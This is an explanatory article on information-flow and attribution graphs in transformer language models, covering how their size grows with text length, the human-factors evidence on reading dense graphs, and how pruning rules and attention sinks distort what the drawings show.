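# Information-flow graphs in transformer models: how they grow with the text, and what is lost when only the strongest connections are shown

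## What an information-flow graph of a transformer shows

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models, including those in ChatGPT and Claude. An information-flow graph is a drawing of what a transformer computes on one piece of text. Its nodes stand for numbers inside the model, and its connections (usually called "edges" in papers) show where one set of numbers feeds into another. The model's prediction of the next word is at the top. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal workings of neural networks, draw these graphs to find out how a model arrived at a particular output.

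### The parts of a transformer

Before a model processes a sentence, a program splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token occupies one position in the sequence. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so after any layer the stream is the original token vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far.

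A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions to the current one. At each position, a head compares a query vector computed there with a key vector from every position it can draw on. It converts the results into attention weights, which are between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. The head then uses these weights to average the value vectors from those positions, and adds a transformed version of the average to the stream.

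The other part is the feed-forward block, or MLP, which works on one position at a time and moves nothing sideways. It consists of many neurons, small units that each compute a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a nonlinear function. In Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, the arithmetic of layer $\ell$ takes two lines:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})$$
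$$h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, and the formulas leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation. The plus signs mean that every component adds to the stream and none overwrites it. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of the final vector came from each source, which makes it useful to draw separate connections.

In models that generate text, information also flows only forward through the text, so the third position can draw on positions one, two and three but not on the fourth. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

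### A graph built by hand

Take the text "Cats like to drink", assume that each word is one token, and suppose that a model with two layers predicts "milk". Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, define a full graph that fits this case. Every position gets one node for its starting vector and then two nodes per layer, one for the vector after attention and one for the vector after the feed-forward block. Four positions with five nodes each make 20 nodes. Each layer then needs these connections:

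| Connection | What it joins | Number per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | A position's vector to the after-attention vector at the same or a later position | 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 |
| Carry-over past attention | A position's vector to its own after-attention vector | 4 |
| Feed-forward | The after-attention vector to the after-feed-forward vector at the same position | 4 |
| Carry-over past feed-forward | The same two nodes, bypassing the block | 4 |

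The carry-over connections correspond to the plus signs in the formulas and represent whatever passes through a layer unchanged. "Cats" has nothing before it, so it receives only one attention connection, from itself, while "drink" receives four. The graph has 22 connections per layer and 44 in all. If each layer had twelve heads and every head were drawn with its own line, the total would be 264.

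Some of the 44 connections cannot affect the prediction "milk". The model makes that prediction from the top node above "drink", and no later layer can move what the second layer computes at the other three positions to that position. Removing the second-layer nodes at those three positions, along with their connections, leaves 14 nodes and 29 connections.

One path through the graph has four connections and starts at the vector for "Cats". An attention connection in the first layer copies information from there to the position of "like", and the feed-forward block at that position combines it with the information from "like", perhaps into something about what cats enjoy. In the second layer, a head copies the result to "drink". A last feed-forward connection leads to the top node, which raises the logit for "milk". Another path carries "Cats" unchanged through the first layer and brings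 it directly to "drink" in the second. In total, 76 paths lead from the four words to the prediction, and 24 of them start at "Cats".

The story about what cats enjoy is invented, but the counts are real. All 76 paths are present in the same computation, and a reader can't tell from the wiring alone which of them made a difference on this sentence.

### What the nodes can stand for

The graph above uses whole vectors as its nodes. Tools have made other choices, and the choice largely settles what a reader can learn.

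The simplest graphs join tokens to tokens, with attention weights as the connections. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) presented a tool meant to show which words a model relates to each other. It draws a line from each word to the words it attends to, with thicker lines for larger weights. In one head of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, "She" attended strongly to "nurse" while "He" attended more to "doctor", which looked like a possible source of gender bias. But every head in every layer has its own pattern, and BERT-Large, a Google model of the same period, produced 384 patterns for each input. An attention weight also gives only the share of attention that a position received. It doesn't show what the head copied or whether the copy changed the output. Above the first layer, the vector at "nurse" already contains information from other words.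 Techniques such as attention rollout multiply the weights through the layers to correct for this mixing. Barez and colleagues recount the open dispute that began in 2019 over whether attention can explain a model's behaviour.

Graphs of representations, like the one for "Cats like to drink", separate the layers and include the feed-forward blocks. They suit a reader who wants to know where the information behind a prediction came from and at what depth it moved. On "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Ferrando and Voita's routes trace the prediction "Mary" back through particular layers and positions. *VISIT* (2023), a tool for drawing the information flow in models such as GPT-2, also treats the layers as sharing one residual stream. The weakness of these graphs is that each node is an entire vector, so a reader can see that information moved from one position to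 another but not what the information was.

A third approach uses the model's parts as nodes, either its heads and feed-forward blocks or its individual neurons. Researchers use it to find which parts do a given job, and they call that subset a circuit. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared both levels of detail in five models on six tasks. The models had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when each node was a head or block, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when each was a neuron.

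Circuits made of heads and blocks contained much the same parts whatever the task. Ablating (switching off) a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks, depending on the method used to score the parts. Neuron circuits were far more specific to their task, but they varied greatly between examples. Typically, only about 4% of the neurons selected for one example also appeared in at least half of the other examples. A coarse graph may therefore mostly describe what the model does on any text, while a fine one may describe little beyond a single sentence.

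Another drawback of neurons is that many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. This is the main reason researchers turned to features.

### Features, replacement models and attribution graphs

A feature is a direction in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, that tends to stand for one recognisable thing, such as the city of Dallas or the intention to name a capital. Researchers find features by training a second network on the model's activations. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a cross-layer transcoder, which takes in the residual stream and learns to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, under a penalty that keeps most of its features at zero. The paper's largest transcoder had 30 million features, but usually only about a hundred are active at any one position.

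Replacing the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder produces a replacement model whose working parts people can hope to label. For an 18-layer research model, the best version agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the replacement model for each prompt they study. They add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the true one as a fixed error term, and they reuse the attention weights from the original run. The outputs then match exactly on that prompt because the correction supplies whatever was missing, so the match is no evidence that the two models work in the same way inside.

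An attribution graph is a drawing of this adjusted model. Its nodes are the active features, the token vectors, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The connection from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source is and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight that links it to the target on this prompt. (For token vectors and error terms the formula is similar, without a separate activity.) The total input to a feature is the sum of its incoming connections, and the feature becomes active if the total passes its threshold. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has activity 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature. It contributes 3. If a "state" feature contributes 1 and an error term contributes −0.5, the input to "Texas" is 3.5, and the drawing accounts for all of it.

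The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is a sum over every route from source to target that passes only through attention heads and carry-over connections. One line in an attribution graph can therefore merge many of the small steps in a graph like the one for "Cats like to drink".

The nodes' contributions can simply be added only because the attention weights are held fixed. Normally, an attention weight depends on the product of a query and a key, and since the weights must sum to 1, a larger weight for one position means smaller weights for the rest. Each node's contribution would then depend on the values of all the others, and no connection could be described by a single number. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model. The first records all the attention weights, and the second uses them as constants, so each head only multiplies and adds. Ameisen and colleagues also fix the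 divisors used in normalisation, and the transcoder replaces the nonlinear step in the feed-forward blocks.

However, the graph records what moved between positions but not why. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the attribution graph shows a connection from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction. This connection is correct but explains very little, because it leaves out how a head picked the earlier "Sally" based on the "Aunt" before it. That step lies inside the frozen weights. Ameisen and colleagues found the same gap on a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where the graph traced the answer "B" to the option marked B but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct.

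The graphs can be informative when attention is not central to the computation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model of the time, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph contained a path from "Dallas" features through "Texas" features to the answer "Austin", as well as a more direct path. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the real model and switched on "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento". A reader hopes an attribution graph will show named intermediate steps like these, which an experiment can then test.

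It is less clear that this requires features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) froze the attention weights in the same way when scoring, but used the model's own neurons as nodes. They tested grammatical agreement, as in choosing "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". In Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference for the right verb when the other neurons were held at their average values. They also recovered a Dallas-style chain of steps in neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) goes further, arguing that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". The boundary between feature graphs and neuron graphs is therefore disputed, but both have the problem of size.

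The number of connections grows roughly with the square of the number of tokens, and in attribution graphs it can reach the millions even for short prompts, so nobody can read the full graph. Almost every tool ranks the connections and shows only the strongest. Ameisen and colleagues report that even then, a graph often keeps hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and people simplify it again by hand. Each cut makes the graph easier to read but may also make it wrong, because many weak connections can together outweigh a single strong one. A simple path also looks equally convincing whether it carried most of the computation or a small part of it. Lindsey and colleagues report that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

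## Why the graph fills up as the text gets longer

Attention causes the growth. Each extra token adds the same few feed-forward and carry-over connections to every layer, but it also adds one attention connection per head for every position up to and including the new one. With $T$ tokens, one head in one layer of a model that generates text therefore has

$$1 + 2 + \dots + T = \frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

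connections. Four tokens give 10, the number of attention connections per layer in "Cats like to drink". For long texts the formula is close to $T^2/2$, so a text twice as long has about four times as many connections. In a model such as BERT, whose heads draw on later positions as well as earlier ones, each head has the full $T^2$.

### Counting connections in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in all.

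| Tokens | One head | All 144 heads | Heads merged in each layer | Last token's pass only, all heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 7,920 | 660 | 1,440 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 727,200 | 60,600 | 14,400 |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 72,072,000 | 6,006,000 | 144,000 |

A tool can merge the heads by drawing one line for each pair of positions in a layer, however many heads connect them. This divides every count by 12, but the number of lines still grows with the square of the text's length, so ten times as much text produces roughly a hundred times as many lines. With merged heads, the text can be only about three and a half times as long (the square root of 12) before the graph has as many lines as it had without merging.

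Removing the connections that cannot affect the final prediction helps even less. This cut 15 of the 44 connections in the two-layer example, but it only removes connections from the last layer, and GPT-2 small has twelve layers. At 100 tokens, its count falls from 727,200 to 667,800.

A more effective restriction is to draw only the pass in which the model processes the last token. A model that generates text can store the keys and values it computed at earlier positions and reuse them, so in this pass each head has only $T$ connections, all ending at the last position. *VISIT* draws graphs of this kind, and the number of attention connections in them grows in proportion to the length of the text. These graphs leave out everything the model did at the earlier positions. For "Cats like to drink", a graph of the last pass would show what "drink" received from "like", but not what "like" had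 received from "Cats". The graph is also still too large to read whole, because *VISIT* includes individual neurons. Each layer has thousands of them, and *VISIT* has to leave most of them out.

### Counting paths

Someone who wants to know how "Cats" contributed to "milk" has to follow a path, and paths multiply far faster than connections. To keep the count simple, suppose that the heads are merged and that each layer offers one way to stay at a position and one way to move to each later position. The moves made in the $L$ layers must add up to the distance $d$ between the start and the end. The number of paths is then the number of ways to share $d$ steps among $L$ layers:

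$$\binom{d+L-1}{L-1}$$

The distance from "Cats" to "drink" is 3, so with two layers the formula gives 4 paths. (The earlier count of 24 counted going through a block and bypassing it as different paths.) In a 12-layer model, there are 167,960 paths from the first to the last of 10 tokens, and about $4.3 \times 10^{14}$ from the first to the last of 100 tokens.

Between 10 and 100 tokens, the number of connections increases about 92-fold, but the number of these paths increases about 2.5 billion-fold. Checking one path per second would take nearly two days for the shorter text and more than 13 million years for the longer one. Keeping the heads separate would multiply both path counts by $12^{12}$, or about 9 trillion, since each of the 12 layers offers a choice of 12 heads. A program can add up the contributions of all the paths without listing them, but there are too many to draw individually.

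### Counting connections in attribution graphs

In an attribution graph, the number of nodes is itself proportional to the length of the text, because each position has its own active features. Anthropic's average in 2025 was 235 active features per token. At that rate ten tokens produce 2,350 feature nodes, and if every pair could have a connection, there would be

$$\frac{2{,}350 \times 2{,}349}{2} \approx 2.8 \text{ million}$$

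of them. This is an upper limit. A source must be in an earlier layer than its target and at the same or an earlier position, and if the features were spread evenly, that would rule out about half of the pairs. With the rougher figure of a hundred from Ameisen and colleagues, the limit is about 500,000.

With 235 features per token, the graph of a 100-token text has 23,500 nodes and at most 276 million connections. This maximum again grows quadratically with the length of the text, but it starts much higher than in GPT-2's attention graph, which has 7,920 connections at ten tokens even when every head is drawn separately.

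### Why the eye loses the lines

A dense drawing is hard to read mainly because its lines cross. Many attention views list the tokens twice, in two parallel columns, and draw lines from one column to the other. Two lines cross whenever one starts above the other and ends below it. If one head's connections are all drawn this way, the number of crossing pairs is

$$\binom{T+1}{4}$$

which grows with the fourth power of the length. "Cats like to drink" has 5 crossings, a ten-token text has 330, and a text of 100 tokens has 4,082,925. Abdelaal, Angerbauer and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations*, compared this two-column layout with two others and judged it the least able to cope with dense networks, since all the lines have to fit into the space between the columns.

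The screen also runs out of room. A common 1,920 by 1,080 display has about 2 million pixels, while GPT-2 small has 72 million attention connections at 1,000 tokens. Even if each line took up only one pixel, there would be 35 lines for every pixel. Designers often make lines partly transparent to reduce the clutter, but Abdelaal and colleagues observed that the lines in a denser network can then look lighter and smoother, which may mislead an untrained reader about how many there are.

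Overlapping lines can also make a drawing ambiguous. Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov (2019) point out in *Node-link or Adjacency Matrices* that it is sometimes hard to tell whether a line ends at a node or passes through it. In the graph of "Cats like to drink", a position's attention connection from itself would lie exactly on top of its carry-over connection if both were straight lines.

### How well people read large graphs

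Yoghourdjian, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Scalability of Network Visualisation from a Cognitive Load Perspective*, measured when people can no longer follow a path in a graph. They showed 42 graphs, with 25 to 175 nodes each, to 22 people with a computer science background and asked them to give the length of the shortest path between two highlighted nodes, or answer "unsure". With an average of two connections per node, more than half of the answers were wrong or unsure once the graph had 100 nodes. The threshold fell to 75 nodes with four connections per node and to 50 with six. In the densest graphs with 75 or more nodes, accuracy was about 17%, no better than guessing.

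The participants' pupil size and most measures of their brain activity rose as the drawings got harder, then fell for the hardest ones. Yoghourdjian and colleagues suspect that people had stopped trying.

Yoghourdjian and colleagues found that the size of the whole graph and its crossings predicted the difficulty of finding a path better than the path's own length or straightness did. An earlier study, *Cognitive measurements of graph aesthetics* (2002), had found that path length mattered most, followed by continuity and crossings. The later study tested a much wider range of graph sizes and densities, which may explain the difference. If its result carries over to information-flow graphs, extra connections make a path harder to find even when they are unrelated to it.

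Information-flow graphs reach these limits quickly. The first three rows of the table below use the full graph defined by Ferrando and Voita, with heads merged. The fourth row uses 235 features per token.

| Graph | Nodes | Connections | Connections per node |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cats like to drink", two layers | 20 | 44 | 2 |
| GPT-2 small, 10 tokens | 250 | 1,020 | 4 |
| GPT-2 small, 100 tokens | 2,500 | 64,200 | 26 |
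| Attribution graph, 10 tokens | 2,350 | up to 2.8 million | up to about 1,170 |
| Attribution graph after pruning | hundreds | tens of thousands | more than 10 |

At ten tokens, the GPT-2 graph already has more than three times the number of nodes at which most answers failed for graphs of that density. Connections per node also increase with text length, so the graph gets denser as it grows. The last row is the most worrying because it describes what people see after a tool has removed most of the graph.

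The comparison is rough. The test graphs had an automatic layout, whereas a transformer graph has fixed rows for layers and fixed columns for positions, which should make it easier to navigate. Line thickness can also guide a reader to a strong path, and readers of an interactive graph can click on a node to highlight its connections, which the participants could not do. But these advantages would have to be very large to make a drawing with 64,200 lines readable.

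### Lines compared with matrices

The main alternative to drawing nodes and lines is a matrix, a grid with one row and one column per node and a mark in each cell where two nodes connect. A matrix has no lines to cross, and a dense graph takes no more space than a sparse one with the same number of nodes. Attention heatmaps are matrices whose cell colours show the attention weights.

The standard comparison is *A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004). It tested people on random graphs with 20, 50 or 100 nodes at three densities, the densest having 3,600 connections among 100 nodes. The seven tasks included estimating the number of connections, finding the most connected node, and finding a path between two nodes. According to Fekete's (2014) summary, node-link diagrams, which draw connections as lines,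 were preferable for small, sparse graphs of 20 nodes. Matrices were more readable for dense graphs and for graphs with more than 20 nodes, except when the task was to find a path.

A matrix is easier to read than a drawing with lines when the graph is dense, but it makes paths harder to follow, and most people draw an information-flow graph to follow paths. A drawing shows a path of several steps as a continuous shape, whereas in a matrix the reader has to find the marked cell, remember which node it leads to, look up that node's row and start again.

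In later experiments, which used more people and mostly sparser networks, people did better with lines. In *Understanding Node-Link and Matrix Visualizations of Networks*, Ren, Marusich and colleagues (2019) asked 600 people 17 questions about a network with either 20 nodes and 19 connections or 50 nodes and 71 connections. Those who saw lines were more accurate and took about a fifth less time than those who saw matrices. Their advantage was smaller with 50 nodes, and the matrix users caught up in speed as they practised.

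Okoe and colleagues tested larger networks, one of 258 cooking ingredients with 1,090 connections and one of 332 airports with 2,126. They gave 864 people 14 kinds of task. Drawing connections as lines worked better for most questions about connections and paths and for remembering information found earlier, while matrices worked better for finding common neighbours and for some comparisons between groups of nodes.

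Okoe's participants could use graphs of 332 nodes drawn with lines, while Yoghourdjian's failed at 50 nodes and a similar density. But Okoe's participants could zoom, move nodes and highlight a node's connections, and many of their questions concerned only a node's direct neighbours. One of them still called the path questions almost impossible beyond two or three connections. Interaction makes a large graph usable for local questions, though there is much less evidence that it makes long paths easy to follow.

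Abdelaal and colleagues tested people's impressions of whole networks by showing 150 participants static images of networks with 500 nodes. Participants matched a network to one of four types correctly 54% of the time with an ordinary drawing of nodes and lines, and at least 86% of the time with either a matrix or a two-column layout. But the two-column layout was the worst for judging which of two networks had more connections, with 76% correct against about 90% for matrices. Matrices were the most reliable overall, though no layout was best at everything.

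At 100 tokens, one attention head has 5,050 connections, more than the densest graph in the 2004 experiment. The findings on dense networks, which favour matrices, therefore apply to a full attention graph. Heavy pruning may leave the graph sparse enough to draw clearly with nodes and lines, which helps to explain why so many tools prune first.

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Attention Model Explorer for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, asked 61 students to rate several displays of attention from 1 to 5. Heatmaps scored higher than line drawings for providing an overview (3.3 against 2.9) but lower for readability (2.1 against 3.4). The study was informal and collected opinions, without measuring whether the students understood the model better. Dong and colleagues also note that heatmaps become unwieldy at around a hundred tokens, because readers have to scroll and lose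 the overview.

### The cost of storing the graph

A drawing of the graph becomes unreadable within tens of tokens, long before the graph takes too much memory to store. At 100 tokens, the attention weights of GPT-2 small fill 144 grids of 100 by 100 numbers, which take up less than 3 megabytes at two bytes per number. At 1,000 tokens, the weights take up 288 megabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold easily, but a drawing of them would need 72 million lines.

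Memory does become a problem for very long texts. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, calculate that at 100,000 tokens a single attention map, the grid of weights for one head, takes up 20 gigabytes:

$$100{,}000 \times 100{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} = 20 \text{ GB}$$

Half of this grid is empty in a model where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, but the usual storage format stores the empty half too. Rosser and colleagues report a total of 3.84 terabytes for Gemma 3 4B, a fairly small Google model with 34 layers of 8 heads. Their own figures imply more, since 272 maps (one per head) of 20 gigabytes each come to 5.44 terabytes. Either total far exceeds the memory of any single graphics processor.

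The model can run without storing all the attention weights. The FlashAttention method computes them in blocks and discards each block after using it, so memory use grows only in proportion to the length of the text. The result is the same as with ordinary attention. Memory becomes a problem for tools that need to keep the weights to draw or rank them afterwards. Rosser and colleagues' algorithm, Stream, avoids this by finding the strongest blocks without storing the full attention maps.

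Attribution graphs would reach the limit sooner. At 235 features per token, a text of 1,000 tokens has 235,000 feature nodes and up to 27.6 billion connections. Storing one four-byte number per connection would take about 110 gigabytes. Rosser and colleagues observe that many recent interpretability studies leave texts of more than 100 tokens to future work, while leading models accept a million.

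## Ranking connections by attention and keeping the strongest

The simplest filter scores each connection locally, usually by its attention weight, and hides the connections with the lowest scores. The model already computes attention weights, so ranking them requires no extra runs and no second network. Unlike scores traced back from the output, however, this ranking ignores what later layers do with the information.

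Tools differ in where they make the cut. Suppose that one head, at the last position of a ten-token text, has these attention weights, from largest to smallest:

0.40, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01

### Four rules for making the cut

A fixed threshold keeps only the connections whose weight is above a set number. At 0.1 it keeps the first three connections on the list, which hold 72% of the attention. *Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) uses this rule to show how BERT classifies a pair of sentences, for example by whether the second answers the question in the first. BERT bases the classification on a reserved token. The tool starts from that token in the last layer and finds every token to which at least one head gives a weight above the threshold. It then repeats the search from each of those tokens, one layer further back each time, and draws the layers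 as concentric rings. The user can adjust the threshold at any point.

DeRose and colleagues reason that a token probably had little influence on another if no path joins them in this graph. This inference is risky because, at a threshold of 0.1, a single weight of 0.09 is enough to break a path. The tool also draws only attention connections, so it leaves out the carry-over connections. *DODRIO* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) offered a similar adjustable threshold for the attention graph of a single head.

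The top-k rule keeps the k strongest connections, however small their weights. With k = 3, it keeps the same three connections as the threshold did.

A percentile rule keeps or hides a set fraction. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018), in *SEQ2SEQ-VIS*, built a tool for finding errors in translation models, which drew lines between the words of the original and the words of the translation. For each translated word, it hid the lowest quarter of the connections. On the list of ten, that removes two (rounding down) and leaves eight, with 98% of the attention. (The description could also mean the weakest connections that together hold up to a quarter of the attention, in which case only four would remain.)

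Such a mild cut helps little when a head has tens of thousands of connections. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies models that divide an image into patches and process the patches as tokens. With 196 patches and a classification token, each head has 197 × 197 = 38,809 connections. The paper's tool shows a histogram of the weights, and the user drags a bar along it to choose the cut. In the paper's example, only the top 1% of connections remain, about 390 lines, which is enough to see that the tokens in that head attend mainly to themselves.

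The fourth rule, cumulative share, keeps connections from strongest to weakest until they hold a set share of the attention. A target of 75% keeps four of the ten, since the first three hold 72% and the fourth brings the total to 80%. This rule controls how much of the attention the drawing shows, while the number of lines varies.

None of these rules has a standard setting, and the choice can change the result. In *HalluZig*, Samaga, Gonzalez Arroyo and Dey (2026) used pruned attention graphs to detect hallucinations, confident statements that are false or unsupported. They averaged the heads in each layer, kept the top 10% of the weights, and trained a classifier on how loops in the graph appeared and disappeared from layer to layer. They also tried keeping 5%, 20% and 30%, and measured accuracy on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. With one way of summarising the loops, the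 score stayed between 71 and 74 at all four cutoffs. With another, it was 75 at 5%, 67 at 10% and 75 at 30%.

Samaga and colleagues chose 10% to balance accuracy against the amount of computation, although it gave the lowest score for two of their three summaries. Some of the difference may be chance, because their scores typically varied by three to five points between repeated runs. They also acknowledge that averaging the heads can hide one head's strong signal. If one head out of 32 gives a token a weight of 0.6 and the others give it almost nothing, the average is below 0.02.

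### What each rule does as the text gets longer

The weights at each position sum to 1, which limits how many of them can be large. If a head has $n$ connections with weights above $t$, those weights total more than $nt$, and the total cannot exceed 1. Therefore

$$n < \frac{1}{t}$$

Keeping only attention weights above 0.1 leaves at most nine connections per head at each position, however long the text is. A fixed threshold like this limits clutter, but it can also remove every connection. When a head spreads its attention evenly over $T$ tokens, each weight is $1/T$. At ten tokens, every weight is exactly 0.1, so none is above the threshold. With no lines drawn, the head appears inactive even though it still averages information from the whole text.

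Uneven attention can fade in the same way. Suppose the text doubles in length and each of the ten weights splits equally between two tokens, and then this happens again. The table shows how many connections each rule keeps at the last position and their share of the attention.

| Rule | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight above 0.1 | 3 (72%) | 2 (40%) | 0 (0%) |
| Top 3 | 3 (72%) | 3 (50%) | 3 (30%) |
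| Lowest quarter hidden | 8 (98%) | 15 (96.5%) | 30 (96.5%) |
| Top 10% | 1 (40%) | 2 (40%) | 4 (40%) |
| At least 75% of attention | 4 (80%) | 7 (76%) | 14 (76%) |

The top-k drawing has three lines at all three text lengths, but the share of attention those lines represent falls from 72% to 30%. A reader can't see this loss unless the tool prints the share next to the graph. The last three rules keep the share roughly steady but draw more and more lines.

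Real attention doesn't have to split like this. If the extra text is irrelevant to the prediction, a head's largest weights may barely change, and then a threshold or a top-k rule loses little. Which case fits better depends on the head and the task.

Across the whole graph, the number of connections kept grows linearly with the length of the text under a threshold or top-k rule, but quadratically under a percentile rule. GPT-2 small has 72 million attention connections at 1,000 tokens. A percentile rule that hides the lowest quarter leaves 54 million, and one that keeps the top 1% leaves about 720,000. A threshold of 0.1 leaves fewer than 1.3 million, and keeping the three strongest per position in each head leaves about 432,000. All four are far too many to draw, so tools also restrict the view to one head, a few layers or the last token.

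The result also depends on whether a rule ranks the connections at each position separately or ranks a whole layer together. In a model that generates text, early positions have fewer tokens to divide their attention among, so their weights are larger. The first token can only give a weight of 1 to itself. If every position in a 100-token text spread its attention evenly, the top 10% of the 5,050 connections would be 505 connections, and 496 of those would belong to the first 31 positions, so the rest of the text would look almost disconnected. A rule that ranks all the weights in a layer together, as *HalluZig* does, therefore favors the beginning of the text.

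### How *VISIT* prunes its graph

*VISIT*, a 2023 tool that draws the last token's pass through GPT-2, shows how these rules work in a complete graph. Its nodes include attention heads, the values they retrieve from earlier positions, and single neurons. It labels each node using the logit lens, a method that passes an internal vector through the model's final conversion step and reads off the most probable token. A node's colour shows how highly its vector ranks the token the model eventually predicts.

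The tool uses a different score for each kind of connection:

| Part of the graph | Score | What the tool draws |
|---|---|---|
| Values recalled from earlier positions | Attention weight | Those with the highest weights in each head |
| Output of each head | Length of the vector | All heads |
| Neurons in the attention output | Activation, ignoring its sign | The most active |
| Neurons in the feed-forward block | Activation, ignoring its sign | The most active |

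A vector's length, or norm, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The tool ranks connections only within each step, so it never compares an attention weight with an activation. It draws stronger connections wider and removes any node that has lost all its connections. Because the tool ignores the sign, the graph also keeps neurons with strongly negative activations, which can make the model less likely to predict a token.

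For "Buenos Aires is the capital of", GPT-2 small predicts "Argentina". In the graph of block 8, the probability of "Argentina" under the logit lens rises from below 1% for the vector entering the block to about 63% for the vector leaving it. The widest line from a head belongs to head 11, which is also labeled "Argentina". The highest attention weight in that head leads back to the value from "Aires", whose four most probable tokens include "Argentina", "Argentine" and "Aires". A reader can trace this path in four or five clicks, which would be hard to do in a table of numbers.

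Katz and Belinkov, who built the tool, based their pruning on an experiment with 100 factual prompts such as "The capital of Norway is". They used GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, and included only prompts that it answered correctly. For each head, they took the 50 most probable tokens for every recalled value and counted how many were also among the top 50 for the head's output. From about the fourth layer on, only the top one to three values had any real overlap with the output. The paper describes the values as ranked by attention weight in the main text but by vector length in the full results, so it is not quite certain which score produced the ranking.

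The longest prompt in the experiment had 14 tokens, so even there three values were more than a fifth of the total. In a 1,000-token prompt they would be 0.3%, and the experiment did not test whether three would still be enough. The overlap measure is also indirect. Two vectors that point towards different words with the same meaning can score zero, and values that each resemble the output very little might still add up to a large part of it. Katz and Belinkov did not remove the low-ranked values from the model to see whether the answer changed.

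They acknowledge that they cannot claim the less active neurons are irrelevant to the prediction, and that a graph that omits these neurons "might give misleading conclusions".

Their own results also show that strong activation can be uninformative. In each of the last six layers, at least one neuron was among the 100 most active (out of 4,096) on more than 85% of the prompts. At least one of these neurons in each layer stood for function words, such as "the", which could not have been the answer to any of the prompts. The logit lens gave these neurons an unusually even spread of probabilities, which suggests that they did little to favour one answer over another, even though ranking by activation puts them near the top of the graph.

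### Attention sinks

Attention weights have a similar but much bigger problem. A head's weights must sum to 1 even when no earlier token is useful. In that case, trained models usually give most of the weight to a token that carries little information, most often the first one in the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) measures the share of attention that lands on the first position and gives a level near 0.5 for an untreated model. In a 160-token text, that is about 80 times the 1/160 that an even split would give. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026), sinks received 60% of all attention in Mistral 7B, an open model with 1,024 heads, on texts of 2,048 tokens. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), the first token becomes a sink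 within two layers even without a special start marker. In a graph of "Cats like to drink", thick lines might therefore run from every word to "Cats" simply because it comes first.

Sinks distort all four pruning rules. Suppose that 60% of a head's attention goes to the sink:

- With a threshold of 0.1, at most three other connections can survive, because the remaining weights total only 0.4.
- A top-3 rule spends one of its three places on the sink.
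- A percentile rule spends some of its quota on the sink at every position.
- A 75% target needs only another 15 points from the remaining 40. The drawing seems to cover three quarters of the attention but may cover little more than a third of what went to ordinary tokens.

Tool designers could leave the sink out and rank only the other connections. The graph would be tidier, but it would not show why the remaining weights are small. The sink holds most of a head's weight, which keeps the other weights small and lets the head add very little to the stream. At the layers tested in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, spreading a head's sink weight evenly over its last 64 tokens did more damage than switching the whole head off.

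### Weighting attention by the length of the vector

A head can give the sink so much weight while adding little to the residual stream because the sink's value vector is usually short. Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues measured this in five models from the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026). The median length of the sink's value vector was between 5% and 30% of the typical value vector length in the same head.

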